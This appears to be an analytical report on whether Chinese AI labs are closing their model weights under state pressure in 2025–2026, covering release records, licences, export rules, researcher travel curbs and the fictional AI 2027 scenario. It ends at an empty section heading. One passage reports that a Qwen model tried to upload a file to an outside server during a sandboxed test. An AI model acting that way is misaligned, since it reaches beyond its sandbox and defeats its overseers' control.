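# State control and closure at Chinese AI labs, 2025–2026: the evidence and what it predicts

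## Chinese AI labs, the state, and what closure would mean

Chinese companies make the world's strongest open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Their American rivals mostly keep the weights private and sell access. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes this contrast without assuming that anyone planned it for geopolitical ends. Since early 2025, though, there have been signs of a shift. Some Chinese companies keep their flagship models closed. Journalists have reported travel limits on leading researchers, officials have blocked foreign purchases of AI companies, and in October 2026 the government published draft export rules that cover advanced models. Observers disagree on whether this amounts to a move from open release towards secrecy and state control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues,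 2025) imagines an extreme version of such a move, in which China merges its best labs into one closed, state-backed project.

Official statements can support either reading. When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some listeners took this as a promise that Chinese labs would keep releasing model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they read too much into it. The phrase dates from a 2017 national AI plan, before the era of large language models, and Xi's next point was that AI must stay secure and controllable. In Webster's view, the leadership wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to trade them off. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke made a similar argument after the October draft, writing in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing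 its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is allowing the releases while making clear that it could stop them.

### The companies and the ministries

Six companies matter most. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, set off the wave of open releases in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, builds the Qwen models, which developers abroad adapt for their own use; AI Singapore built a model for Southeast Asian languages on one of them. ByteDance is the company behind TikTok. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi series, and its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, rivals leading American systems on several benchmarks. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was closing in on the frontier so fast that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, also releases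 models openly.

The ministries answer to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export controls. In a press interview, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a MOFCOM spokesperson said that the Foreign Trade Law makes the ministry and other departments responsible for listing the technologies that may not leave China freely. The spokesperson added that MOFCOM has revised this list, the export catalogue, with the Ministry of Science and Technology since 2001. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated one version as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad under any circumstances, and they need a licence for restricted ones, which are far more numerous.

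The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services, data and the AI products that companies offer to the public in China. Its 2023 generative AI rule commits the state to giving development and security equal weight. The same model can come under both MOFCOM, which is concerned with whether valuable technology is leaving the country, and the CAC, which is concerned with the model's output to Chinese users.

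### What "open" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of openness for AI models. Near the closed end, customers send requests through an API, an interface to a model that runs on its owner's servers. At the next level, they can also fine-tune the model there, which means training it further on their own examples. At the open end, anyone can download the weights (the model's trained parameters), the training data and all the code, and use them without restriction. Most Chinese releases fall between hosted access and full openness. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classifies DeepSeek's R1 as an open-weights model. The company published the weights and the code needed to run them, but not the training data.

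The big step on this ladder is the one from API to download. A company that offers only an API can raise the price, refuse a customer or switch the model off. Once the weights are out, copies go on working whatever the company or its government decides later, so a state that wants to keep a capability at home has to act before release. (That "anyone" can run a downloaded model is a generous way to put it. The most capable ones, as Webster points out, can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity.)

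Rivals can also learn little from a model's weights about how to build the next one, so a lab can publish every model it makes and still keep back much of what its competitors want. To build the next model, rivals need the training methods, and *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) lists what the makers of models such as R1 commonly leave out: the data and how they processed it, the complete training code, the training schedule, and the hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training).

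In Chinese official language, "open source" mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. An official pledge to support open source therefore promises less than the same words would in ordinary software. People also call a whole model family open or closed when its owner publishes some versions and withholds others. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models scientists use, classes such families as "mixed" until it is clear which release a scientist means. A claim that a company has "closed" its models likewise needs to specify which model is meant and which earlier one it is being compared with.

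R1 is the natural baseline. DeepSeek (2025) released it on 20 January 2025, saying it matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading reasoning models. DeepSeek published the code and weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It also released a technical report and six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1, and it allowed others to train models on R1's answers. *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, from Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share models, traces much of what China's open-source community did in 2025 to R1's release.

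The releases have continued since. In November 2026 People's Daily reported that Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, by its account the largest open model in the world. It also cited an industry ministry count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper and the report praised the industry, but anyone can check whether the weights are available.

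Closure means a retreat from what DeepSeek did in January 2025, when it released the weights of its best model under a permissive licence, along with a technical report. A company could stop doing any of these. It could also publish the weights months late, or publish only its smaller models, and still call itself open. DeepSeek's training data was never public, so the absence of training data today is not evidence of closure.

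### Withholding, restricting and directing

Talk of China "closing" its AI tends to run together three changes that have different causes and need different evidence.

A company may keep a model closed because it wants to charge for access, even if the state hasn't ordered it to. Webster observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, and wanting to sell access is enough to explain that.

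The state may restrict the movement of people across the border, through passports and travel permits, or of technology, through export licences. These controls can grow while labs continue to release model weights openly. On 22 October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). That is more state involvement than DeepSeek faced in January 2025, but the outcome is still an open release.

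The state may also direct research by deciding who works on what and whose chips they use. Only this form of control would amount to a national project. It would leave distinct evidence, such as researchers moved between companies, computing power pooled across companies, or rivals sharing their model weights.

If a Chinese company stops releasing the weights of its flagship model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it made a business decision or an official privately asked it to stop. Webster considers it certain that the government could stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means", and the other means may leave no written record. It is safer to draw conclusions from a release. Officials could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not, and Webster concludes that they saw no unacceptable risk in those models.

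He does not extend this to future models. He thinks their growing skill at cyberattacks could push Beijing towards control. He finds less convincing the popular idea that the Party will act because it fears dissidents using open models, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach a large Chinese audience unnoticed, with or without AI.

### China in *AI 2027*

The most detailed picture of a Chinese national AI project comes from a fictional forecast. AI 2027 was published on 3 April 2025 by Kokotajlo and his co-writers at the AI Futures Project, who admit that much of it is guesswork. Its leading Chinese lab, DeepCent, and its American rival, OpenBrain, are both invented. The writers name DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as real Chinese companies with strong AI projects.

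In the AI 2027 scenario, China's General Secretary, who had previously distrusted software companies, begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026. At that point China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Companies first share information through a new mechanism. By the end of the year they are sharing weights and dividing tasks between their data centres, and over about a year all the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The state also sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant new data centre and secure offices and housing to which the researchers eventually move.

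The numbers are easy to misquote because Kokotajlo and colleagues give separate figures for the computing power the collective uses and the part located in the zone.

| Date in the scenario | Share of China's AI computing power | Share of new chips going to the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | almost 50% works for the collective | over 80% |
| End of 2026 | no figure | 90% or more in one note, 80% in another |
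| February 2027 | 40% stands in the zone | 80% since mid-2026 |
| August 2027 | 60% stands in the zone; DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere | close to 100% |

In the scenario's main text, "almost all" of China's computing power is working for DeepCent in August 2027, but the shares in the accompanying note add up to 75%. Anyone scoring the scenario should allow for a margin of error that large.

In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, which it has not released. They have been planning a theft since mid-2026, because China is falling behind on algorithms as a result of its weaker models. They may get only one chance, so they have had to consider whether to steal the earlier Agent-1 or wait. The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because the Chinese have cut the zone off from outside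 networks and divided it internally. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace by August, mainly because it has too few chips.

In the scenario, China's leadership first pools the labs to catch up, then isolates the combined project because it fears sabotage. The mid-2026 chapter describes no export rules for models and no ban on publishing weights. A stricter export catalogue is therefore weak evidence that China is following the scenario, while a transfer of chips from several companies to one would be strong evidence.

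### How far to trust the evidence

Published rules are the best evidence of what the state requires, as long as binding provisions are distinguished from proposals. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces an announcement of 16 October 2026 that contains both. The two ministries invited comments until 15 November on draft additions to the export catalogue, but they also imposed a binding duty, effective immediately, on exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. Even binding rules don't show how strictly officials will apply them.

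A company's release page is nearly conclusive evidence of what the company released, since the first failed download would expose a false claim. It is poor evidence of motive, and its labels tend to overstate how open the release is. DeepSeek, for example, called R1 "fully open-source" but did not release the training data.

A statement from a named official commits the ministry to a position, which is useful even when the position is self-serving. The MOFCOM spokesperson predictably described the October revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. The spokesperson also said the ministries had consulted major companies beforehand, which is easier to believe because it has no obvious propaganda value. Posts from an affiliated account such as Yuyuan Tantian are somewhat weaker evidence. They probably reflect what officials want known, but no official has put their name to them.

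Press reports based on unnamed sources need the most caution, but they are often the only evidence about the early stages of a policy. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July 2026, reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) credits Reuters and adds that the account of who attended came from three people without permission to speak to the media. ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) also relies on Reuters, and its only new reporting is that Alibaba and ByteDance did not immediately answer a request for comment. The three articles therefore amount to one piece of evidence. Reuters itself cautioned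 that the measures were still under discussion, might cover only future models and might never take effect.

A report like this is more credible when a second newsroom confirms it with its own sources or an official document supports it. In October the spokesperson confirmed that the ministries had sought the views of major companies, but did not confirm another part of the Reuters story, a plan to treat leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

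## Which Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and why

Alibaba is the clearest case of a Chinese lab that withholds its best models. Since 2024 it has sold access to its top Qwen models without releasing their weights, with one exception in August 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot have continued to release the weights of their flagship models. Alibaba began withholding weights about two years before the official talks on foreign access that Reuters reported in July 2026, so those talks cannot have been the original reason.

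### The release record

The table covers the main flagship releases of these three labs. "Service launch" is when customers could first use the model through the company's app or API.

| Model | Company | Service launch | Weights published | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | same day | 671 billion | MIT |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Alibaba | January 2025 | no | not disclosed | none |
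| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | modified MIT |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | no | 1 trillion | none |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | December 2025 | 685 billion | MIT |
| V4-Pro (preview) | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | same day | 1.6 trillion | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, text-only version | 2.4 trillion | Alibaba's own |
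| V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 10 September 2026 | same day | 552 billion | MIT |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November 2026 | no | 2.4 trillion | none |

DeepSeek usually publishes its weights fastest. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, found in *DeepSeek V4* that both V4 preview models could be downloaded on launch day. When DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could at first find the update only on the API and could not confirm that DeepSeek planned to release the weights. He later added that they had appeared. A survey of the industry made before the weights appeared would have listed DeepSeek's flagship as closed.

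Moonshot and Alibaba have waited longer between launching a model and releasing its weights. Alibaba took nine days to release the weights for Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were out on 5 November. A lack of downloadable weights in the first two weeks is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay closed. Qwen4-Max is different because Alibaba has promised to release only smaller versions.

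The last DeepSeek entry in the table, V4.1-Flash, is an unusual flagship because DeepSeek (2026) describes it as the smallest model in a new family. It still beat V4-Pro on the company's benchmarks, and from 14 September DeepSeek sent V4-Pro customers to it instead. A larger V4.1-Pro was still to come at that point. That model will be a better test of DeepSeek's openness than another release of Flash, which DeepSeek offers under the MIT licence.

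Z.ai was an open lab until at least the middle of 2026. In April Willison counted its 754-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 among the largest open-weight models, and GLM-5.2 followed. A newsletter article, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, reports that GLM-5.3 came out on 14 August and matched Kimi K3 on a composite of benchmarks, but it doesn't mention a licence. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax unveiled a new model in early August and planned to open-source it.

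The big consumer internet companies have tended to publish some models and keep their strongest closed. In 2025 ByteDance published a 36-billion-parameter model, Seed-OSS, but offered its stronger Doubao models only as a paid service. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published smaller Hunyuan models and sold access to the strongest through its cloud. Baidu, the search company, moved furthest towards openness. Its founder, Robin Li, had argued for closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the ERNIE 4.5 family under the permissive Apache licence.

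### The Qwen-Max line

For most of Qwen's history, Alibaba has offered both open and closed models. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, traces the split to 2024, when the Qwen team described its first generation as having a "large open-source model", Qwen-72B, and a "large closed-source model". An early Max model, Qwen-Max-0428, was available only through Alibaba's chat service and API. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max the same way in 2025 and compared it with the open Qwen2.5-72B.

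Alibaba released Qwen3-Max next, in September 2025, and kept it closed, as it had every earlier Max model. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Hits 1 Trillion Parameters But Drops Open Source Access* (2025) called this a departure from the lab's tradition and a major strategic shift, which overstates the change. Alibaba was also still publishing strong open models. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* describes one, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, an open-weight model for text and images released alongside Qwen3-Max.

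Other accounts date the change differently. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the start of the closed Max line to January 2025, while *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the closure of top-tier Qwen models to late 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "flagship". Alibaba has several times called its largest open model a flagship while selling a stronger closed one. If "flagship" means the most capable model on offer, Alibaba's flagship was closed from 2024 until August 2026.

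Databases can make a company look more closed than it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists Alibaba's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* as a closed-weights model released on 16 February 2026, with a score of 147 on its capabilities index. It also lists an open-weight Alibaba model from three days earlier with a score of 148. A company can sell a hosted model with closed weights while giving away an equally good one, so a count that includes only the hosted model will record a closure even though outsiders still have access to a comparable model.

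Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned abruptly in early 2026, soon after the Qwen3.5 release, and the Chinese technology site 36Kr reported that four colleagues followed him. Lin had said in January that the team was "stretched thin" and that meeting delivery demands took most of its resources. Alibaba responded by having senior management supervise Qwen more closely and by promising more investment. The newsletter AI Central, under the heading "The suits take over", linked that spring's closed releases to this closer supervision.

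That story doesn't fit the dates very well. The Max models were closed while Lin was technical lead, and the first open one came after he had left. Bloomberg credits Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, with leading the company's push for open weights, according to a Ukrainian version of its coverage (Сизов, 2026, *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*). Senior managers may have cared more about revenue than the researchers did, but closer supervision led to the first open Max model.

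Competition better explains Alibaba's decision to release Qwen3.8's weights. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai traded the lead among open models. Within days of Moonshot announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, claiming that it was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026) noted in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* that Alibaba had so far shown neither benchmarks nor weights. Alibaba launched the service on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week. It released them on the night of 12 August, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026).

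In the model card, Alibaba's Qwen team announces the first open release of a "Qwen-Max-class model". The wording is careful because the downloadable model differs from the paid service. The download handles only text and always writes out its reasoning before answering. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max also takes images, can skip the reasoning and has built-in tools. It reads up to a million tokens (word fragments) by default, compared with about 262,000 for the download unless the user extends it. The release was less open than DeepSeek's R1 because it left out some of the model's features, carried a more restrictive licence and, at the time, came without a technical report.

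Three months later Alibaba went back to keeping its flagship closed. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reported that the new model would be available only through Alibaba's API and apps. A Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), added that smaller versions would follow "soon", which is how Alibaba had handled most earlier generations. Bloomberg gave no reason for the decision.

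However, Alibaba had already released the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which its release notice, quoted by Willison, called "an early preview of the architecture used in Qwen4". That model has 125 billion parameters, about a twentieth of Qwen4-Max's total. So in November Alibaba withheld one very large trained model and whatever it had learned from training it, but rivals could already study the architecture.

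### Why a company would close a model

A lab pays for training once, before it has a single customer, and copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. It has to recover the money from whatever it sells afterwards. Suppose that running a model costs $1 per million tokens and that the lab needs another $1 on top to pay for training. The lab must charge $2. A hosting company that downloads the weights has no training bill and can make a profit at $1.20. (The figures are invented, but any lab that publishes a model and then tries to live on serving it has this problem.)

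Alibaba has more to lose than most from releasing its best models openly, because it owns a cloud business. If Qwen's best model runs only on Alibaba's computers, every customer who wants it becomes a cloud customer and may also buy storage and other services. AI Central reports that Alibaba aims for $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year, and has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years. In March 2026 it launched Wukong, a platform of AI agents for businesses. Wukong connects to the 20 million users of Alibaba's workplace app, DingTalk, and was to distribute the closed Qwen3.6-Plus. Releasing that model as a free download would have helped competitors sell something similar.

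It makes sense, then, to give away small models and charge for large ones, because small models attract developers. Alibaba counts more than 460 published Qwen models, over 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Many of these developers may later want the stronger model, which is available on Alibaba's cloud.

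Keeping a flagship model closed gains Alibaba only some months of exclusive sales. Its closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The open Qwen3.8-27B, small enough to run on a good laptop once compressed, scored 52 when it came out in August, so customers who had waited got a better model for free.

### Licences as a middle course

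Labs that want the publicity of an open release without the price competition can also publish the weights but restrict who may sell access to them. Moonshot and Alibaba both moved toward this approach during 2026.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | nobody |
| Qwen3.8-27B | nobody |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | nobody, but very large products must display the model's name |
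| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max, open version (August 2026) | hosting companies and makers of AI work assistants with revenue above $50 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | all hosting companies and makers of AI work assistants, whatever their revenue |

The thresholds are easier to exceed than they look. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the K3 licence, which counts the total revenue of the host and its affiliates. A large cloud company is therefore already over the limit and needs Moonshot's permission before it sells any access to K3. Under the Qwen Community License that covers Flash-Next, even a tiny start-up needs permission to rent out the model, though businesses may run it freely for internal work. Forkast, a news site, saw Alibaba and Moonshot as creating a new class of open model in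 which the developer takes a share of the host's revenue.

The licences are good evidence of motive because their terms protect the developer's income from serving the model. A government worried about foreigners acquiring a capability would have no reason to care whether a host's revenue was $19 million or $21 million, and letting any foreign company run the model internally does nothing to keep the technology in China. Companies that write these terms are plainly worried about rival hosts, which makes it more likely that they had the same worry when they kept a model fully closed.

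Rival hosts have not always undercut the developer, though. On the day Moonshot published K3, Willison found seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The licence may have discouraged discounts, or a 2.8-trillion-parameter model may be expensive to run. One day of prices isn't enough to determine which. Either way, Moonshot at first lost less from openness than you would expect from the simple argument, and very large models may be safer to publish than mid-sized ones because so few companies can serve them.

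### Cases that cut the other way

DeepSeek is the hardest lab to reconcile with the view that serious labs must eventually close their models. In the Chinese announcement of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said it would try to widen the model's deployment, and invited organisations with about 2,000 GPUs (AI chips) and a storage cluster to get in touch. It also cut its own API prices the same day. It was recruiting the kind of outside host that Alibaba's licence is meant to restrain. DeepSeek has no large cloud business to protect, and if it is short of chips, outside hosts can serve customers it would otherwise turn away.

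Moonshot sits between the two. It doesn't own a major cloud, so an open flagship brings it attention it would otherwise have to buy, and its licence lets it collect payment from the largest hosts. This approach seems to be working well enough for Moonshot to repeat it. On Kimi's page for K3.1 Pro, the company advertises the model as its most capable open-weight release.

Investor pressure is a weaker argument for closure than it first appears, although in theory shareholders want revenue and dislike giving away an expensive asset. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August and promised to publish the weights, its shares rose 4.5% in early New York trading and 7% in Hong Kong, according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). Investors were probably reacting more to the model's quality than to the licence, but the promise evidently didn't deter them.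 Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Since then, Z.ai has published GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and MiniMax has announced another open release. A listing may push a company to charge more or tighten its licence, but it hasn't forced these two to stop publishing.

Alibaba priced Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max had cost overseas. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, so Alibaba doesn't seem to be seeking a premium. If it closed Qwen4-Max for commercial reasons, it presumably wanted volume, offering a low price that customers can get only on Alibaba's cloud. That fits the cloud revenue target, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed it.

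Alibaba's other possible reason is safety. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba removed training data that would have improved the model's attack skills, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomberg linked the new safeguards to worries about the cyber risks of open-weight models. A company with those worries might well keep its strongest model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse. But Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot had taken similar safety steps, and Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro. Safety may therefore have been a factor in Alibaba's decision, but not the deciding one.

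### Whether the state ordered any of this

No account of these closures traces one to a government order. The commercial explanation is sufficient for the models of 2024 and 2025, and the timing makes government involvement unlikely. In January 2025, Alibaba was selling the closed Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek published R1. Officials who wanted to keep China's best models in the country would probably not have restricted Alibaba first and left DeepSeek alone.

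Alibaba's release in August 2026 is more informative. Officials had reportedly met with Alibaba and other companies to discuss limits on foreign access. Some weeks after that report, Alibaba published the weights of its most capable model for the first time. If officials had already decided against such releases, Alibaba would almost certainly have known, so they either had no objection or hadn't decided yet.

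The case for suspecting state influence is strongest with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba launched it a month after the ministries imposed pre-export registration and one day after the comment period on their draft rules ended. An official may have privately asked Alibaba to keep the model closed, or the rules may have had that effect without any order, because Alibaba's lawyers wanted to avoid a new and uncertain procedure.

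But Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in the same weeks under the same rules. Stan reports that Alibaba's own charts show K3.1 scoring 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 48.5 for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba said its model beat K3.1 Pro on other coding tests, so the two are roughly comparable. A general ban on exporting models this capable would have covered both. The state may still have instructed Alibaba alone, perhaps because of its size or its cloud business, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The simpler explanation is that Alibaba returned to its old practice.

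### Counting open flagships

Of the three labs in the table, DeepSeek and Moonshot had open flagships at the end of 2025, and Alibaba's was closed. The same is true in early December 2026. From mid-August until mid-November 2026, all three published the weights of their best models, apart from short delays after launches and the features missing from the open Qwen3.8-Max. Including Z.ai would make the count three open out of four at the end of 2025, and also in December 2026 if GLM-5.3 is open like its predecessors.

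The sample covers only three or four companies and favours open ones. Adding ByteDance, which kept its best models closed in 2025, would lower the open share for that year. Tencent and Baidu own cloud businesses, as Alibaba does, so they have many of the same reasons to keep a model closed. Across the whole industry, the open share is probably below two thirds.

Even so, the count does not support the idea of a general retreat from openness since 2025. Alibaba has made its best model open only once since 2024, for three months from August 2026, so it returned to its usual practice when it closed its best model in November. Licences have tightened more steadily. Moonshot asked little of hosting companies in July 2025, but a year later it required large ones to sign an agreement. Alibaba now requires an agreement from every company that hosts Flash-Next.

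## Travel restrictions on AI researchers, founders and their families

The Chinese state controls where some of the people who build AI models may travel, although there is no evidence that it ordered any lab to close a model. In early 2025 officials advised AI leaders not to visit the United States. By September 2026 some of those leaders needed permission for any trip abroad, and a few needed it for their spouses and children too. Nearly all of this comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The exception is a published State Council regulation on leaving and entering the country, which is narrower than much of the press coverage suggested.

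### From advice to permission

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 February 2025. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary of the Journal's report, says the authorities were discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting the US or its allies unless absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, also citing the Journal, adds that the instructions were issued in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, and did not amount to a ban.

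The Journal gave two examples. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, and the founder of another large AI start-up cancelled a trip to the US in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. The second example is more informative, because people decline conferences for many reasons, while an instruction in 2024 means the guidance predates DeepSeek's R1 and the attention that followed it.

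Two weeks later, on 14 March 2025, the technology site The Information reported a stricter measure at DeepSeek itself. *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 2025) said the company had restricted some of its AI research staff. According to a summary by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave China without approval. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody knew how many the measure covered.

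On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring certain AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint reprinted the story as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said some private-sector engineers previously had to report foreign trips but did not necessarily need approval. Reuters relayed Bloomberg's report the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), but said it could not immediately verify it.

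Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that China had extended its travel restrictions to families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, explains that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's permission even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several people about the requirement, and officials reportedly plan to add more names over time. According to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), Bloomberg also said that listed people and their families can still travel with permission, and that it is unclear whether the requirement covers every listed person's family.

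The restriction on families evidently doesn't apply to everyone who works with sensitive technology. An executive at a well-known mainland AI chip company told the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報, *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that its staff with access to secrets, himself included, had faced exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. He said his spouse and children could travel as before, and his children could still apply to study abroad. He is a single anonymous source, but Sing Tao found him independently of Bloomberg. If he is right, staff with access to secrets at at least one AI chip company needed approval to travel well before 2026.

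### Who needs permission, and who gives it

The people on the list are start-up founders, researchers and executives. According to Bloomberg's sources, the authorities add individuals because they are critically important to the country, rather than just for their seniority or employer. In principle, a young engineer who devised an important training method could be on the list while her boss is not. Nobody has published the list or its length. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the affected group growing to several thousand researchers, but Bloomberg said it was unclear how widely the restrictions would apply, so that number is best treated as a guess.

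It is just as unclear who approves the trips. Bloomberg's sources referred only to "relevant authorities". Bloomberg sent its questions to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is weak evidence that the ministry runs the system.

The largest gap in these reports is what happens after a refusal. None of them describes a refused application, an appeal or a penalty for travelling anyway. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* asserts that a traveller without clearance gets no boarding pass, but nothing in Bloomberg's May story supports that detail. An employer that holds an employee's passport can enforce a refusal by keeping it. If the employee still has the passport, border officers would have to know that the person needs permission. The approval rate also matters, because the system amounts to a ban if the agencies refuse most requests, but is a nuisance and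 a way of keeping track of people if they approve nearly all of them.

China has run systems like this for decades. Under the State Secrets Law, people whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security. State-owned companies hold the passports of senior executives and Party officials. Nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers have also faced travel restrictions for years. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) and a Korean account, *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (헤럴드경제, 2026), both report that these restrictions covered relatives in some cases.

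| Group | Why these people | Form of control | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff and Party officials at state companies | their post | employer holds the passport | covered in some cases |
| Nuclear scientists and leading university researchers | sensitive work | permission to travel | covered in some cases |
| DeepSeek research staff, reported March 2025 | key role in research | parent company holds the passport | no report of it |
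| Listed AI professionals, reported May 2026 | individual importance | approval before each trip | some, reported September 2026 |

It is new for the state to restrict travel at private companies and to choose people one at a time. Much of China's best AI talent emerged after ChatGPT's release, as Bloomberg observed, and mostly at private companies, so a system built around state employers would miss most of it. Extending the restrictions to families caused more alarm than the original list did, but it has the longer precedent.

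### The exit and entry rules of September 2026

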